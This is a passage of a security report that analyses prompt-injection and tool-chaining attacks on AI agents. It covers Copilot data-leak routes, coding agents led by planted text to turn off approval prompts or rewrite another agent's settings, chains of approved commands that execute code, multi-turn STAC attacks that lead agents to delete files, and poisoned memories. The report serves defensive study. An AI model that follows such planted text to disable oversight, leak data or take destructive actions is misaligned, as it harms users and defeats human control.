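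The browser policy was already a hard barrier, but it restricted only the first server the browser contacted, not where the data ended up.

A rule that covered the final destination of image requests would have stopped the zero-click attack, however well the email was phrased and however many people received it. The simplest such rule would block all remote images in Copilot's answers. Under a less restrictive rule, Microsoft's server would sign the address of each approved image, and the chat window would reject any address without a valid signature. This would block addresses composed by the model, provided that the server did not automatically sign everything the model wrote.

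Reddy and Gujral compare eight possible measures but ran no experiments, so their conclusions are predictions. They expect strict lists of permitted addresses, a strict browser policy, signed images and human approval to stop the automatic theft, but do not expect tagging untrusted text or scanning outgoing data to do so. Their predictions about address lists and browser policy are plausible only if "strict" excludes services that forward requests, since Copilot already had a list of permitted domains.

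This kind of barrier would not stop other parts of the attack. The victim could still click a disguised link, unless the rule covered links too. Copilot could still follow the planted text and give the victim a false answer, such as the wrong bank details for a supplier. Users would also lose some useful images and previews.

Another option is to keep mail from unknown outsiders out of any prompt that contains internal documents. Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak would then fail "by design", yet they list the same measure as failing against zero-click theft in their comparison. The first judgement is more convincing if code enforces the separation and applies it to the chat history too, because the attacker's instructions and the internal data would never be in the same prompt. But an employee who wants to compare a client's email with an internal draft needs both in one prompt, so this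 separation would remove much of what makes Copilot useful.

### The same way out in later attacks

Willison (2025) wrote on the day of the disclosure that attacks using links to leak data had already appeared in "a dozen different products". Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's changes after EchoLeak included removing labelled links and embedded images from incoming mail and adding options to limit Copilot's use of outside messages. Cleaning the incoming text would not by itself prevent a model from writing a data-leaking link in its answer.

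A browser policy also cannot block requests that the agent makes from the provider's servers. In ShadowLeak, hidden instructions in an email directed ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to find sensitive data in a connected Gmail account and visit a web address containing that data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the leak might not appear in the records of the victim's browser or company network. Researchers reported ShadowLeak in June 2025, the month EchoLeak was disclosed, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

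In January 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot that needed one click on a genuine Microsoft link. The Hacker News reports that Copilot's safeguards against leaks applied only to the first request, so the attackers told it to do everything twice. Copilot then kept fetching new instructions from their server, and these could request more data based on earlier answers. This made the read primitive much stronger than EchoLeak's, which relied on one choice by the model. Microsoft 365 Copilot was not affected.

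SearchLeak, which Varonis disclosed in June 2026, affected the business version of Copilot. Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, lists security codes, emails and meeting details among the data at risk. The victim had to click a link that contained instructions for Copilot. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* explains that a timing flaw caused the browser to process an image in the answer while the text was still arriving. The browser then contacted Bing's image search, which fetched the attacker's address. Bing was on the list of permitted domains that Ravia had published a year earlier.

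Varonis called SearchLeak critical, but Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* reports that Microsoft scored its severity at 6.5 on the grounds that the attack requires a user to click. The National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 because it assumed no click was needed.

Varonis found the next flaw, CoSnitch, which mainly concerned the personal version, by questioning Copilot. IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft Copilot svela l'input segreto che ha permesso di violarlo* describes how the researchers asked about the web addresses that open the assistant. Copilot first answered that an address could not make it run a prompt automatically, but later named an undocumented setting that did so. An assistant's claims about its own design take some work to check, but this answer replaced a search through the code. Microsoft fixed the flaw on 18 August 2026.

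On 3 December 2026, the research team that had found EchoLeak, by then part of Cato Networks, published three new zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot under the name ReLeak. All three began with an email, as EchoLeak had, but each used a different method to get the data out. According to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026), Copilot refused a direct instruction but followed the same request when the email presented it as a routine business requirement. The injection classifier therefore still had much the same weakness that EchoLeak had exploited.

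- In the first, the browser loaded an image through Bing, which forwarded the data. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, notes that SearchLeak had used a similar channel, but with a click.
- In the second, Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing an outside address. Microsoft's background services processed the file and contacted the address one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file.
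- In the third, Copilot ran a program that sent the data directly from its code interpreter, an isolated environment for running code.

Cato's researchers used AI agents to write test emails, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. They reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft fixed the code interpreter on 17 September, the file route on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Cato knew of no affected customers and quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

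Cato sells security products, so it has an interest in that verdict, but the details largely support it. Microsoft closed the routes that researchers reported, but Copilot could still write an address that reached an outside server through another Microsoft service. A browser rule is also too narrow to stop the file attack, because Microsoft's own servers sent the data.

The code interpreter failed differently, because the rule isolating it was right but the enforcement was faulty. Microsoft's documentation promised that no network traffic could enter or leave the interpreter, which would have stopped the theft by that route, but the researchers found a way through the isolation.

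## Coding agents that can write to their own settings

EchoLeak allowed an attacker to read a company's documents through an office assistant. A coding agent, which edits and tests software on a programmer's computer, also lets an attacker change files. If the agent can change the settings that restrict it, one planted instruction may be enough to remove the restrictions.

Since mid-2025, researchers have found this weakness in many of the best-known coding agents. Vendors often fixed it within weeks, but several fixes covered only one file or one mode. Researchers then found another file that gave the same result.

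### A write primitive that comes with the product

An attacker targeting ordinary software usually starts by looking for a flaw, such as a buffer overflow, that lets them change data they shouldn't be able to. Kaplan (2026), in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, points out that a coding agent has a write primitive as part of its core function. The attacker only has to plant text that the model will follow.

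Several controls limit this primitive. The agent normally works inside a workspace, the folder that holds the project, and has to ask before writing elsewhere. Some agents also protect particular files inside the workspace. Most agents ask the user for approval before running a command, unless it is on a list of permitted commands.

The agent reads many of these limits from settings files, so a change to the right file can lift them. Some settings files also name programs for the agent to start. For example, many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. A local MCP server is a program that runs on the user's computer, and the agent starts it with a command stored in a configuration file. Anyone who can write to that file can run a command, even if the agent's command tool requires approval.

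### How one setting removed Copilot's approval prompts

*GitHub Copilot*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes one of the clearest cases. Copilot's agent mode runs inside VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. Rehberger noticed that it could change workspace files without approval, and that it saved the changes immediately instead of showing them for review. One of those files held the project's editor settings, and one setting turned off every approval prompt. The setting was experimental, but the standard version of VS Code included it.

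Rehberger put instructions in a source file comment. When he asked Copilot about the file, the model followed the comment and added the setting, which took effect at once. Copilot then ran a command from the same comment without asking him first. The attack worked on Windows, macOS and Linux, and the instructions could also have come from a web page or a bug report. Rehberger also made a version with invisible characters, but it was unreliable because models often refused to follow it.

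The approval prompt stops being a separate layer of defence if planted text can make the agent turn it off. Suppose the agent follows planted text half the time and the user rejects nine in ten hostile commands. With the prompt on, a hostile command runs 5 per cent of the time. If the same text can first turn the prompt off, this rises to 50 per cent, and every later command runs without review.

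The changed setting also stays in the project until someone removes it, so the attacker does not have to change it again. Rehberger adds that a hijacked agent could copy the planted instructions into other projects, and that developers who shared those projects would spread the instructions further.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft replied that it was already tracking the problem, and fixed it in August. The public record, MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), gives CVE-2025-53773 a severity of 7.8 out of 10 and notes no known exploitation. It lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, although Rehberger demonstrated the flaw in VS Code, which is a different product.

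### Settings outside the project folder

Moving sensitive settings outside the workspace protects them only if the agent needs approval to write there, as most agents do. Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent, already kept its settings in the user's personal VS Code configuration. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* reports that Amp could also write outside the project folder without approval, so the location gave no protection.

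The same file listed both the permitted commands and the tool servers, so an attacker could finish the attack in two ways. Planted text could make the agent add a command to the permitted list and then run it, or add a made-up tool server, which Amp started immediately. Sourcegraph fixed the flaw within a few days of Rehberger's report in July 2025.

Amazon's coding editor, Kiro, had a similar flaw when it was released on 15 July 2025. According to Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro*, the agent could write to its list of permitted commands and its tool-server file, both in the workspace. Amazon Web Services (AWS) fixed this in early August. According to AWS's bulletin *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), the new version asks for confirmation before such writes in Supervised mode. The bulletin describes no such confirmation in Autopilot, the other mode.

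A year later, *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026) described the same kind of attack on newer versions of Kiro, based on joint work with Eran Segal of Kodem Security. This time the attack targeted the user's personal tool-server file, outside the project. Kiro could change this file without approval and reloaded it after each change.

The test used a web page that looked like normal technical documentation but contained tiny white text on a white background. Kiro asked for permission to fetch the page, as it should. It then followed the hidden text, registered a new tool server and ran the attackers' program, which sent the computer's name, the user's name and the operating system to the researchers. In some cases Kiro displayed a warning and asked the user to approve the new configuration, but it loaded the configuration whatever the user answered.

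Fishbein reports that the attack worked within one or two attempts. It might be harder in practice, because the user in the test told Kiro to fetch the page "and follow the instructions". A request for a summary would give the model less reason to act on the hidden text. But developers do ask agents to follow installation guides, so the test scenario is plausible.

Fishbein and Segal reported the flaw in February 2026, and AWS told them in April that it had been fixed. Fishbein found the fix in version 0.11.130 and writes that Amazon decided not to give the flaw a CVE number, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. In June, however, AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) described insufficient restrictions in the file-writing tool of Kiro versions before 0.11. Its example was a different file, which lists tasks the editor runs when a user opens a folder. The two reports may describe the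 same underlying weakness, since in both cases the agent could write to a file that another part of the product would execute.

### When one agent changes another's settings

After Rehberger's first reports, some vendors stopped their agents from changing their own settings without approval. This did not protect developers who use several agents on the same project. Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* describes how planted text gets Copilot to change the configuration of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The next time the developer starts Claude Code, it reads the altered file and runs the attacker's program. Claude Code could then change Copilot's settings.

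Kaplan independently found the same technique with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both agents usually refused a direct request to weaken their own settings, although a Codex version two minor releases older had complied. When he put instructions for both agents in one file, they recognised the attack. He then split the instructions between two files, one that only Claude Code reads by default and one that only Codex does. Each agent saw only a request to create a settings file for the other, and complied.

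This result shows that a model's refusal can depend on seeing the whole plan at once. Each agent's settings looked like an ordinary project file to the other. Kaplan describes his own experiments without giving success rates, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it would work.

The Codex sandbox did not prevent it either, because it made Codex's own configuration folder read-only but left the rest of the project writable, including the files that configured Claude Code. The agent did not have to leave its sandbox, because a different program later carried out the instruction outside it.

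Kaplan compares this to a start-up script for PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line program. A program with few privileges can change the script, which then runs with full privileges the next time an administrator opens PowerShell. The delay can also make an attack harder to trace, because nothing harmful happens in the session where the agent reads the planted text. The second agent may start hours or days later.

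Willison, in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, commented that "sensible agents" had locked down their own settings, but running several agents together reintroduced the vulnerability. He resolved to run them in a locked-down container, an isolated environment on the same machine.

### When the editor itself carries out the attack

Protecting every agent's settings would still leave the editor's settings exposed. In December 2025, the researcher Ari Marzouk published a group of flaws under the name IDEsaster (an IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor with built-in tools). The Hacker News (2025) reports that he found more than 30 flaws over six months, 24 of which received CVE numbers. They affected Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline, among others. Marzouk said that some attack chains worked on every AI-based editor he tested.

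In one of these chains, the harmful write looks like routine work because many projects contain JSON files. A JSON file can give the web address of a schema, which describes what the file should contain, and the editor fetches the schema automatically to check the file. Planted text gets the agent to read a secret and then write a JSON file whose schema address points to the attacker's server and includes the secret. The editor sends the secret to that server when it requests the schema.

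This attack only requires the agent to read and write, because the editor provides the outgoing channel, much as the browser did in EchoLeak. Protecting settings files would not stop it, since the file is ordinary project data, and neither would requiring approval for web access, since the agent never uses the web.

Other IDEsaster chains led to command execution. Editors often run helper programs, such as code checkers, from a path stored in their settings. The agent changes that path so that the editor runs a hostile file from the project instead. The Hacker News notes that these chains require the agent to have write access without approval, which was the default for workspace files.

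Marzouk blames a gap in vendors' threat models, their assumptions about what an attacker can do. The editors' features had seemed safe for years because a person decided when to use them. An agent that acts on text from strangers can use them without that decision, even if the editor's code hasn't changed. Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'* adds that the same chain can work on any AI editor built on the same base software, so one discovery may apply to many products.

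### Code that runs before the first prompt

An attacker who supplies the project may not need the model, because project files can contain hooks, which are commands that an agent runs automatically at certain points, such as the start of a session. To guard against hostile hooks, Codex first asks whether the user trusts the project, then shows each hook for a separate review. It also calculates a hash (a short fingerprint) of each hook's definition so that it can require a new review if the definition changes.

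Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) found a way around the second check. A project can also define a tool server, and Codex started that server as soon as the user trusted the project, before the hook review and before the user typed anything. The server's program could do what the hook review was meant to prevent without ever going through it.

Claude Code had no equivalent hook review, so Datadog looked for other ways to run code there once the user had trusted the project. When Claude Code starts, it calls Git, a version-control program, to learn about the project. A project's settings can change the list of folders the computer searches for programs. Datadog put its own program named "git" in a project folder and moved that folder to the top of the list, so Claude Code ran it automatically. The program then called the real Git, and Claude Code carried on normally.

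Neither attack involves prompt injection, so a better-trained model or an injection classifier would make no difference. The remaining protection is the user's decision to trust the project, which is hard to make well because a command can be hidden in so many places. Datadog also notes that the hash covers only a hook's definition, not the contents of any script the definition refers to.

Attackers already use this approach. Datadog cites a campaign that Microsoft described, in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to open hostile projects containing tasks that VS Code then ran. In another case, three malicious software packages installed Claude Code hooks that ran whenever someone reopened an infected project.

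Some products have lacked even the first check. The Next Web's *A single config file in a cloned repository could steal your AWS* reports that a configuration file in a project could make Amazon Q Developer, another AWS coding assistant, start a hostile tool server without asking for consent. The server received the developer's AWS credentials. The security company Wiz reported the flaw on 20 April 2026, and Amazon fixed it on 12 May. AWS's *Arbitrary code execution via crafted project files in Kiro IDE* (2026) describes a similar problem in Kiro before version 0.8.0, where just opening a hostile project could run code.

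### Two approved commands that together run anything

Asking for approval before every command would constantly interrupt developers, so many agents keep a list of seemingly safe commands, such as those that search or display files, that can run without approval. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* shows why such lists are weak. The security company got three popular agents to run arbitrary code, each from a single prompt. It did not name the agents because the vendors were still working on fixes.

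One agent had a short list and filtered out well-known options that make a command run another program. It also asked for approval before creating a file. Trail of Bits found two approved commands that the filter did not restrict:

- **Git** can display a past change to a project. It also has options that determine the text of its output and save that output to a file. This gave the researchers a write primitive that did not require approval.
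- **ripgrep**, a search tool, has an option that passes each file through another program before searching it. The researchers used it to execute the file that Git had just written.

The attack needed both commands, because Git created the file but did not run it, and ripgrep had nothing hostile to run without that file. The agent checked the commands separately, and both passed. To catch the attack, it would have needed to detect that ripgrep was using a file Git had created.

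The other two agents failed more simply. The first allowed a code-testing command with an option to run the tests through any program the caller names. In the second, the model supplied only a search term, and the agent's code built the command. The search program parsed a term that began with a hyphen as an option and executed a file that the agent had created earlier.

A vendor can block each option once a researcher reports it, but common tools have hundreds of options, and Trail of Bits calls filtering them a losing battle. It considers an agent considerably safer if the agent's own code builds the command and puts a standard separator before the model's text. The search program's code interprets the separator and treats everything after it as data, so the separator, unlike a marker in a prompt, does not rely on a model's judgement.

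Amazon Q Developer had a related weakness in 2025. It ran several search and display commands without confirmation, and attackers could plant text that made it use them to run code. It also allowed two network-testing commands that could leak data by looking up specially written domain names. AWS then required confirmation for all of these commands.

Commands that need no unusual options can be dangerous too. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* describes an experiment in which researchers invented a software library and posted a bug report with instructions to download and run a program. Cursor recognised the danger and refused, while a demonstration agent from Anthropic complied. The researchers then submitted a proposed change adding a new package to the library's requirements. When a user asked Cursor to review the change, it installed the package to test it, and the package's installation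 script ran the attack. Cursor had much less reason to refuse this time because installing requirements is a normal part of testing code.

### A systematic study of eight agents

Most of these discoveries came from researchers looking for one flaw at a time. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025) examined eight widely used coding agents component by component. Four were VS Code extensions, and four came with their own editors. The paper uses code names for the agents (A1 to A8) because vendors were still repairing the flaws.

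The team first listed each agent's tools and the places where an outsider could insert text. They then intercepted the messages between agent and model while running test prompts, some from existing benchmarks, and watched for changes to settings. Finally, they studied the agents' code. Five agents were open source. Two of the others ran parts of their code on the vendor's servers, so the team could only observe their behaviour.

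Lee and colleagues reported 15 security issues across five agents. Five were errors in how agents split up and check commands, three were problems with approval, three involved file access, two let the model call a tool the user had disabled, one was a faulty command list and one was a leak through a diagram. They also found complete attack chains that let an attacker run arbitrary commands through five agents and leak files from anywhere on the computer through four. None of these chains required the user to approve a harmful step.

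Limits on file writes often failed at small details. Of the seven agents with file tools, only one correctly handled symbolic links, which are folder entries that point to a file elsewhere. A hostile third-party module could include such a link, and an agent that followed it would leave the workspace without detecting it. A4 could write outside the workspace even without a link, because its command check accepted any line that contained a permitted name. An attacker could pass the check by adding that name as a comment after a hostile command.

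A3 let the model decide whether an action needed approval by setting a field in its reply. An attacker could plant text instructing the model to set that field to "false". The approval check added no independent protection, because the same text controlled both the action and the decision to allow it. This is a shared failure, a weakness that lets one attack through several layers.

The amount of access an outsider needed also varied. Three agents always included the project's file names in the prompt, so an outsider could attack them through the name of a single file in a third-party module, even if the user never opened the file.

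The study's figures show which chains exist but don't measure how often they succeed, which also depends on the model and the wording. The results date from September 2025, and vendors have changed these products many times since. The more lasting finding is that the individual flaws were ordinary programming errors and permissive defaults that became serious because an outsider could combine them through the model.

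### What limits each write and what completes the attack

| Tool | Primitive | What limits it | What completes the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, 2025 | Writes to files in the project | Approval before each command | A setting that turns approval off |
| Amp, 2025 | Writes to files inside and outside the project | A list of permitted commands | A longer list, or a new tool server |
| Kiro, 2026 | Writes to the user's tool-server file | Approval for commands and some other files | Automatic reloading of the file |
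| Claude Code and Codex together, 2026 | Each writes to the other's settings | Refusal to change its own settings, and a sandbox for Codex | The developer starts the other agent |
| Several AI editors (IDEsaster), 2025 | Reads a secret and writes a data file | The agent may have no web access | The editor fetches an address in the file |
| Unnamed agent tested by Trail of Bits | Writes a file through an approved command | Filters on options, and approval for new files | A second approved command that runs the file |
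| Codex, 2026 | The attacker supplies a project settings file | Trust in the project, with a separate review of hooks | Codex starts the tool server before the hook review |

In every row, the last step is a normal feature of the agent, the editor or a standard command, and the attacker only has to write what that feature will read. Once the write has succeeded, the last step is usually almost certain to work, so a chain that looks long may have only one uncertain step, which is getting the model to follow the planted text. The Codex case doesn't need that step, but it does depend on the user trusting the project.

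### Where vendors dispute that there is a flaw

Vendors have disagreed with researchers over how serious these attacks are, and sometimes over whether they exploit a flaw at all. Some vendors told Lee and colleagues that the reported behaviour was intended. Lee and colleagues attribute this response largely to security policies that exclude attacks in which the user takes the first step, such as fetching a web page.

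Rehberger demonstrated Copilot changing Claude Code's settings. Microsoft judged the problem not severe enough to fix immediately, though it might improve its protections later. GitHub confirmed the findings of a separate report about the command-line version of Copilot but, according to sarelta in *GitHub Copilot CLI Vulnerabilities Allow Remote Code Execution and Malware Download*, called them "a known issue that does not present a significant security risk". The response to the IDEsaster chains that affected Claude Code was a security warning.

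AWS fixed the first Kiro flaw but said that injecting instructions required "local system access". Rehberger disagreed, because the planted text could arrive in an uploaded file or a tool's output. Fishbein later used a web page to demonstrate a remote attack on a newer version, and AWS's bulletin of June 2026 described the flaw it covered as open to "remote unauthenticated actors".

AWS also issued no CVE for the first Kiro flaw. It issued none for the 2025 command flaw in Amazon Q either, although Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* describes the impact as the same as that of the Copilot flaw, which did get one. This matters because many companies use CVE numbers to decide which updates are urgent.

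The vendors' position is most reasonable for projects that the user has explicitly trusted. Developers have always taken a risk by running a stranger's code, and a prompt such as "Do you trust this folder?" gives some warning. The position is much weaker for text planted on a web page. A developer who asks an agent to read documentation has not agreed to run a program from it, and usually cannot tell that the page contains one.

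### Which remedies are hard barriers

A refusal by the model makes an attack harder but does not prevent it, as Kaplan's divided instructions show. The same is true of a warning that the agent ignores, a filter on command options, and an approval decision that the model makes itself. The Stack reports that Michael Stepankin, a GitHub researcher, found Claude Sonnet 4 the most resistant model in his tests of Copilot but could still trick it reliably. He concluded that users need to confirm what the model does.

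A confirmation prompt can block an action whatever the model has been persuaded to do, but only if the program waits for the answer and the user understands the question. Kiro showed a warning but did not wait for the answer. Rehberger recommends showing users every change before saving it, or at least asking before the agent writes to files and folders whose names begin with a dot, where developer tools usually keep their settings. Asking before those writes would have interrupted many of the attacks above, but not one that used an ordinary JSON file with a hostile schema address. A user who approves dozens of changes a day may also approve a bad one.

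Settings can be a hard barrier if the agent cannot change them. Both Claude Code and Codex let an administrator set system-level rules that project settings cannot override, such as a ban on the mode that skips approval. Kaplan notes that someone has to set up these rules for each agent, since neither enforces them by default. The rules protect only the settings that the administrator thinks to include, and they do not cover the editor.

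A sandbox around the agent is another hard barrier, but it has to protect every file that a program outside the sandbox will later read and act on. These files include the settings of the agent itself, other agents and the editor, as well as task lists, hooks and tool-server files. Datadog argues that a list of dangerous environment settings will always be incomplete, because any program can give such a setting a new meaning. A list of dangerous files probably has the same problem.

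A safer design puts the editor, the agents and their tool servers in one isolated environment that contains no valuable passwords or keys. A hostile settings file can still run a command, but only inside that environment. For agents that work without supervision, NVIDIA recommends a separate virtual machine (a simulated computer) with restricted network access, and considers a container on the developer's machine less effective. Datadog gives similar advice for opening unfamiliar projects.

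Isolation has drawbacks. Containers take work to set up and maintain, and Lee and colleagues found that A6's sandbox blocked all network access, including legitimate requests. Developers also need credentials for some tasks, such as publishing a new version, and each credential they add gives a successful attacker more to steal. When they copy the finished code out of the isolated environment, the attack can resume on their own machine if they also copy the project's settings files.

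## Attacks assembled from permitted tool calls

Approval rules usually apply to one action at a time. An attacker can get around them by combining individually allowed actions to produce an effect nobody would have approved, as Trail of Bits did with two approved commands in a coding agent. Agents that handle documents, email and payments have the same weakness even if their software has no flaw, because the attack needs only ordinary tool calls.

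### Why every call can pass

A hypothetical company lets its office agent read staff records, edit files in project folders and share those folders with approved contractors. It forbids sending salary data outside the company. A program checks each tool call before it runs.

| Tool call | What the program checks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Read the salary list | Whether the user may read staff records | Allowed |
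| Copy the list into a project folder | Whether the folder is internal | Allowed |
| Share the folder with a contractor | Whether the contractor is on the approved list | Allowed |

The contractor now has the salary data, although the program applied each rule correctly. None of the rules required the program to check where the folder's contents had come from.

A check that considers only the current call gives the same verdict whatever happened before. All three calls are also part of normal work, so the company can either allow them and miss the attack, or block them and disrupt that work. Adding more checks of the same kind doesn't reduce the attacker's chances, because permitted calls pass all of them.

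The harmful step may look less risky than another step in the chain. If an agent shares a folder externally on Monday and copies a salary list into it on Friday, the salaries are disclosed by the internal copy.

### How STAC builds a chain

Li, He and colleagues (2025) automated the construction of such attacks in *STAC* (Sequential Tool Attack Chaining). Unlike in indirect prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who speaks to the agent over several turns. In practice, the attacker could be someone who has taken over an account or who shares an agent with other people.

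The method has four steps:

1. **Planning the calls.** GPT-4.1 receives a description of the environment, its tools and a type of failure to aim for. It plans two to six tool calls, of which only the last may reveal the harmful goal.
2. **Running them.** GPT-4.1, in a separate role, executes each call in the environment and compares the result with the intended one. If a call fails, it changes the parameters, the order or the choice of tool.
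3. **Writing the conversation.** Another model, Qwen3-32B, works backwards from the tested calls. For each one except the last, it writes an innocent-sounding user message that would lead to it.
4. **Attacking the agent.** The agent under test receives these messages, calls and results as the history of its own conversation. GPT-4.1 then has up to three turns to get it to make the last call, and adapts to each reply.

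In one example, the user asks the agent to compress an important document to save space, then to delete the original because the compressed copy is enough. Finally, the user asks it to delete all ZIP files, which destroys the only remaining copy.

The method produced 483 cases with 1,352 sets of interactions between user, agent and environment. They cover ten failure modes, such as ignoring an implied risk or trusting a tool's output without checking it. Four of the simulated environments are complex and deal with banking, travel, office work and spam filtering, while another 62 are simpler.

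### How often the chains worked

By the third turn, the attacks had succeeded in 91.2 per cent of cases on average across eight models. The success rate was above 90 per cent for every model except Magistral-Small (77.8 per cent), which was sometimes unable to carry out the request. Agents recognised and refused the attack in fewer than 4 per cent of cases.

These figures overstate how much chaining itself contributes. The full method succeeded in 95.1 per cent of the 390 cases from the complex environments, but a single message asking for the final goal succeeded in 72.8 per cent, so the agents would usually have taken the harmful step without any preparation.

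The set-up also favoured the attacker, who knew the tools, the stored data and the starting state. The agents had not taken the earlier steps, so the test measured whether they would finish a job they appeared to have started. Li and colleagues argue that a real attacker could forge a record of those steps, since some agent programs accept old message logs. GPT-4.1 also judged the results of attacks it had planned, and the figures come from single runs.

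A smaller test used a real file server and web browser, and the attacker knew only the tools' descriptions. On 32 matched tasks, attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with prepared chains and 12.5 per cent without. These results are probably a better guide to what an outsider could achieve, although the sample is small.

The harm from a successful chain also depends on the agent's permissions. Someone who controls an account can often delete its files without using the agent. The agent increases the danger when it has more access than the user, or when it can act faster or less conspicuously.

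### Defences that ask the model to consider the whole conversation

Li and colleagues tested five defences, all of which add text to the agent's system prompt. Two only warn the model, one with a list of the ten failure modes and the other with a form of Spotlighting that marks the user's words. The summary defence tells the model to restate what the user has been trying to achieve over the whole conversation. The reasoning defence tells it to weigh the harms and benefits for everyone affected before each tool call, taking earlier requests into account. ToolShield adds safety guidelines drawn from previous attacks in the same environments.

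The table shows the share of the 483 attacks on GPT-4.1 that had succeeded by each turn.

| Defence | First turn | Second turn | Third turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 92.5% | 93.4% |
| Spotlighting | 85.3% | 91.7% | 92.5% |
| List of failure modes | 85.1% | 91.7% | 93.2% |
| Summary of intent | 79.3% | 84.7% | 87.0% |
| Reasoning about harm | 58.6% | 80.5% | 86.7% |
| ToolShield | 68.5% | 75.6% | 78.1% |

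The reasoning defence initially reduced attack success the most, by 28.8 percentage points, but by the third turn the reduction was only 6.7 points. More than half of the attacks that failed at the first turn succeeded at the second. After a refusal, the attacker had lost only one message and could try again with the forged history still in place.

ToolShield's protection lasted better, though it used lessons from the test environments. With the reasoning defence, between 79.5 and 86.3 per cent of attacks on three other models had succeeded by the third turn.

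Giving the attacking model the exact wording of the defence made it less successful. Against the reasoning defence, its final success rate fell from 86.7 to 79.5 per cent. It began generating counterarguments to the defence, such as claims that the request was hypothetical, and these gave the agent new reasons to refuse. A more skilful attacker might have kept the conversation natural and used the information better.

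### Newer models and planted text

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar attack on newer models in *AgentLAB*, with up to 20 turns. Chains of harmless-looking calls succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1, 95.9 per cent on Gemini 3 Flash and 73.3 per cent on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. On Claude, attempts to talk the agent into the whole harmful task succeeded only 27.2 per cent of the time. The Claude results are stronger evidence that chaining helps attackers than the STAC comparison is, because the more direct approach usually failed.

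Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful prompts, cut the success rate of chaining to 48.6 per cent on GPT-5.1 and 46.7 per cent on Claude, so some chains probably contain at least one message that looks suspicious by itself. A safety reminder in the system prompt was less effective, with success rates of 75.7 per cent on GPT-5.1 and 57.9 per cent on Claude.

Attackers can also build chains from planted text. Suppose the user asks for a calendar entry and the attacker wants the agent to send an email. The planted text first gives the agent a reason to search the mailbox, and the search then makes sending an email look like a natural next step. On GPT-5.1, this chained approach succeeded 21.5 per cent of the time, compared with 2.1 per cent for a single direct planted instruction. Neither approach worked on Claude. The test let the attacker place text at several points and revise it as the agent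 worked, which someone who can send only one email could not do.

### An instruction that waits in memory

An attacker can also spread a chain over time by planting text that gets an agent to save a false memory. This gives the attacker a delayed write primitive. In the invented company, the false memory might be that a certain contractor normally receives the salary list for checking. It would have no effect until someone asked the agent to prepare the payroll, perhaps weeks later.

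*Hidden in Memory* (2026) demonstrated this kind of attack on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models. Outside content caused the assistant to store an invented fact about the user, which it could retrieve and use after the content was gone. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that one model saved the false memory in up to 99.8 per cent of attempts. Once an agent had retrieved such a memory, it took the attacker's intended action 60 to 89 per cent of the time. The whole attack has a lower success rate than either step, because the assistant also has to retrieve the memory at the right moment.

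Like the email in EchoLeak, the planted entry has to match what the user asks in order to be retrieved. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that retrieval also depends on the memory system, which may summarise entries, merge them or delete old ones.

A test of delayed attacks must rule out the agent rereading the hostile text. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) does this with four separate sessions. The agent saves a malicious rule in the first, does harmless work in the next two and encounters the trigger in the fourth, with the earlier conversations deleted. But the user tells the agent to save any compliance rules it finds, which makes the first step easy.

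Poisoned memories can get past defences that stop direct instructions. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, they succeeded 38.8 per cent of the time on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the model on which planted tasks never worked. The entries looked like user preferences, such as liking to automate uploads. A detector for malicious instructions cut the rate only to 32.7 per cent, but repeating the user's actual request at each step cut it to 8.1 per cent.

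### Seven gaps in a grid of 28

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers published up to April 2026 and sorts attacks and defences by seven layers of an agent system and four time spans. The first three time spans cover attacks that take effect at once, later in the same session, or in a later session. The fourth covers slow drift in behaviour and triggers hidden in a model's weights.

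Seven of the 28 combinations had no defence:

| Layer | Time spans with no defence |
|---|---|
| The underlying model | Later in the same session; a later session; drift or hidden triggers |
| Tool execution | Drift or hidden triggers |
| Coordination between agents | Drift or hidden triggers |
| Outside components, such as tool servers and software packages | A later session; drift or hidden triggers |

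Several defences were claimed to cover memory attacks across sessions, so these attacks are not among the gaps. Only human review was claimed to cover tool attacks across sessions.

The grid is a rough guide because one person classified all the papers, and a filled cell records only a claim that a defence works there. Chu found that none of ten security benchmarks tested attacks across sessions, so nobody could compare those claims.

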